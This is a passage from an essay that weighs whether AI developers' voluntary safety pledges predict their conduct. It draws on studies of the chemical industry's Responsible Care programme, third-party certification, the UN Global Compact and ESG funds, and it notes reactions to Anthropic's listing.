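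Many safety advocates remain unconvinced. Nolan reports that shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a more mixed assessment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He supports Amodei's position on state laws and agrees that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. He objects mainly to the "race to the top", Amodei's strategy of getting rivals to copy Anthropic's good practices. He considers Anthropic's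 version of the top "still woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think that getting rivals to match it justifies speeding up the race to superintelligence.

He adds that the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to be ahead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that it also works when Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could lose some of its lead and still influence its rivals, which makes the strategy a weaker reason for keeping its unilateral delays short.

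## What studies of pledges in other industries found

Evidence from AI companies can't reliably show whether pledges predict conduct, because there are only a handful of companies and most of their pledges are only a few years old. In other industries, researchers have followed hundreds of companies for a decade or more and compared each company's pledges with its conduct.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, because people who did not live near a plant rarely distinguished one company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) recounts that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council,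 responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental commitments that every member had to adopt.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and planning for emergencies. The codes prescribed procedures but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

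Members had also promised to make their policies public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 of their plants with nine questions about those policies, and only about one in ten answered all nine, according to figures in Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014). When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required them to share.

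### Emissions

US law makes larger chemical plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies.

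The effect of membership is hard to isolate because a dirty plant may improve quickly without any pledge if it has cheap improvements left to make, or slowly if it depends on old technology. King and Lenox first adjusted for each company's emissions, size and other characteristics, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They then compared each company before and after it joined or left, which removes the influence of permanent differences between companies, and found no significant effect. Few companies joined or left during those years, so the second test could easily have missed a real effect.

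The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully say it had signed the pledge and then reduced its pollution, although non-members were improving at least as fast. After 1990, progress sped up only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

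Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) better accounts for the fact that dirtier companies were more likely to join. It uses influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. But that pressure should not change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants whose owners joined for such reasons still pollute more than similar plants, the cause is probably membership and not the kind of company that joins.

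They applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled nearly four years of average reductions. One possible reason is that membership reduced the pressure from campaigners and regulators to cut pollution further. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no significant effect on average. The evidence that membership increased pollution is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not reduce it.

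Economists who want to know whether a programme works try to separate its effect from existing differences between the companies that join and those that don't. An outsider who only wants to predict a company's conduct should count both. Suppose the companies that joined would have polluted 20% more than the others anyway, and joining raised their pollution by a further 15.9%. A member's plant would then emit 39% more than a non-member's, and membership would be a useful warning sign.

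### Accidents

Responsible Care seems to have been better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for which companies joined, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed affected the decision to join but not the number of accidents. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 per 100.

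Li and colleagues suggest in their draft that preventing accidents is in a company's own interest. An explosion can wreck a plant and kill its staff, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Companies may therefore have used the safety codes as practical advice on preventing accidents, which they already wanted to do. The benefit may not have lasted. In the same draft, Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents from 1995 to 2010, perhaps because non-members had caught up by then.

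### Outside certification

In 2002 the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by independent auditors.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members of a voluntary program with those of other plants, before and after the program introduced third-party certification, and found that certification had no significant effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

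| Study | What it measured | Plants | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Membership and emissions | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Slower improvement, or no clear difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Membership and emissions | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Membership and accidents | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
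| Vidovic and colleagues | Certification and emissions | 821 | 1996–2010 | No clear effect |
| Li and colleagues | Certification and accidents | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No clear effect |

One explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it met any particular level of emissions. Another is that laws and regulations had come to cover most of the original Responsible Care activities. The share covered rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. The draft also found that certification reduced emissions, but the published article did not confirm this.

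An evaluator who only confirms that an AI developer followed its own testing procedure would be doing much the same thing as these auditors, and less than METR has done at Anthropic.

### The Global Compact and socially responsible funds

The United Nations Global Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive, and must then report on its progress each year. The Compact does not check the reports, and in its early years it removed companies only after they had failed to report for several years.

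Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which were members of the UN Global Compact. They used a rating agency's lists of each company's "strengths", such as recycling programmes and human rights policies, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste and labour controversies. After joining, members' strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations relative to non-members, but their concerns also rose, by 0.71. When members were compared only with companies of similar size and profits, the increases were 0.96 for strengths and 0.49 for concerns.

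Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided expensive ones. Closer scrutiny of companies that had made a public promise could also explain the rise in concerns. When Berliner and Prakash tested for this, they still found an increase, but the evidence was weaker. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 42 members, but they are a reason to be careful with scores that reward AI developers for having a policy. Earlier research that Berliner and Prakash cite found that a company's environmental concerns were associated with its actual pollution, while its strengths were not.

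Investment funds can make similar promises about the companies they buy. In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) studied 147 US funds that described themselves as focused on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. They compared these funds with 2,428 others run by the same managers in the same years, between 2010 and 2018. Companies in the ESG funds had significantly more violations of labour and environmental law, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue than companies in the other funds.

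Yet the same companies had better ESG scores. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that these scores rose with the amount a company voluntarily disclosed but were unrelated to its compliance record or emissions. Fund managers who relied on the scores could therefore have bought shares in companies with poor records in good faith. Some funds may also have meant only to avoid companies whose environmental or social problems threatened those companies' profits, although 22 of the 25 largest funds gave ethical criteria for choosing or avoiding shares without mentioning financial consequences. The study is a less direct comparison for AI developers because the funds make the promises while other companies break the law. It is more relevant to safety grades, which can also rise with disclosure.

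### How far the comparison goes

These studies are better evidence about AI companies' pledges than about their warnings. Responsible Care's members promised to be careful but did not warn that their products might kill everyone. The closest equivalents to their pledge in AI are safety frameworks and shared promises such as the White House commitments. Companies also made these under public pressure and often worded them as procedures.

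A shared pledge can protect an industry's reputation without reducing the harm it does. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry's Responsible Care pledge began. AI developers have a similar interest in one another's reputations, because an accident at one of them could lead to strict rules for all of them.

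The nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent. US plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to regulate themselves, and Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox cite, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the government could punish those that broke the rules. Twice the institute gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There are also few frontier AI companies, but they compete fiercely, and Congress has given no agency comparable power over the training of models.

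Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Chemical plants report emissions every year, while a developer that has not yet caused a catastrophe may be careful or lucky. Suppose one company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1% chance. Their chances of getting through five years without one are 99.5% and 95.1%, respectively. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, so five years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a company is the safer of the two.

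Outsiders therefore have to rely on smaller incidents and test results, which may not measure the risk of catastrophe. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution, although the same companies had promised to reduce both. Similarly, an AI developer may get better at preventing people from misusing its models without getting better at keeping the models under control.

AI executives would also die in the extinction they warn about, whereas a chemical executive can live far from the plant. In this respect, catastrophe is more like an explosion at a company's own plant than like pollution, which is some reason to expect more care. But an executive's own safety is a tiny part of what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives on average, but it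 lowers the executive's own risk of death by only 1 in 10,000. An executive who owns 2% of the company bears $20 million of the cost, far more than most people would pay for such a small reduction in that risk. An executive's fear of dying is therefore not enough to justify every precaution that would be worth the money to the public.

A more important difference may be the kind of people who join. Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after the public had turned against them, and those with dirtier plants were more likely to belong. Some AI leaders worried about catastrophe before they had a company to defend, and entered the field partly because of that worry, so concern may attract more careful people to AI than Responsible Care attracted as members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) allows that the owners of a closely held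 private company may give up profits for the public good. That exception is less likely to apply once a company has many outside shareholders, as Anthropic and xAI's parent company now do.
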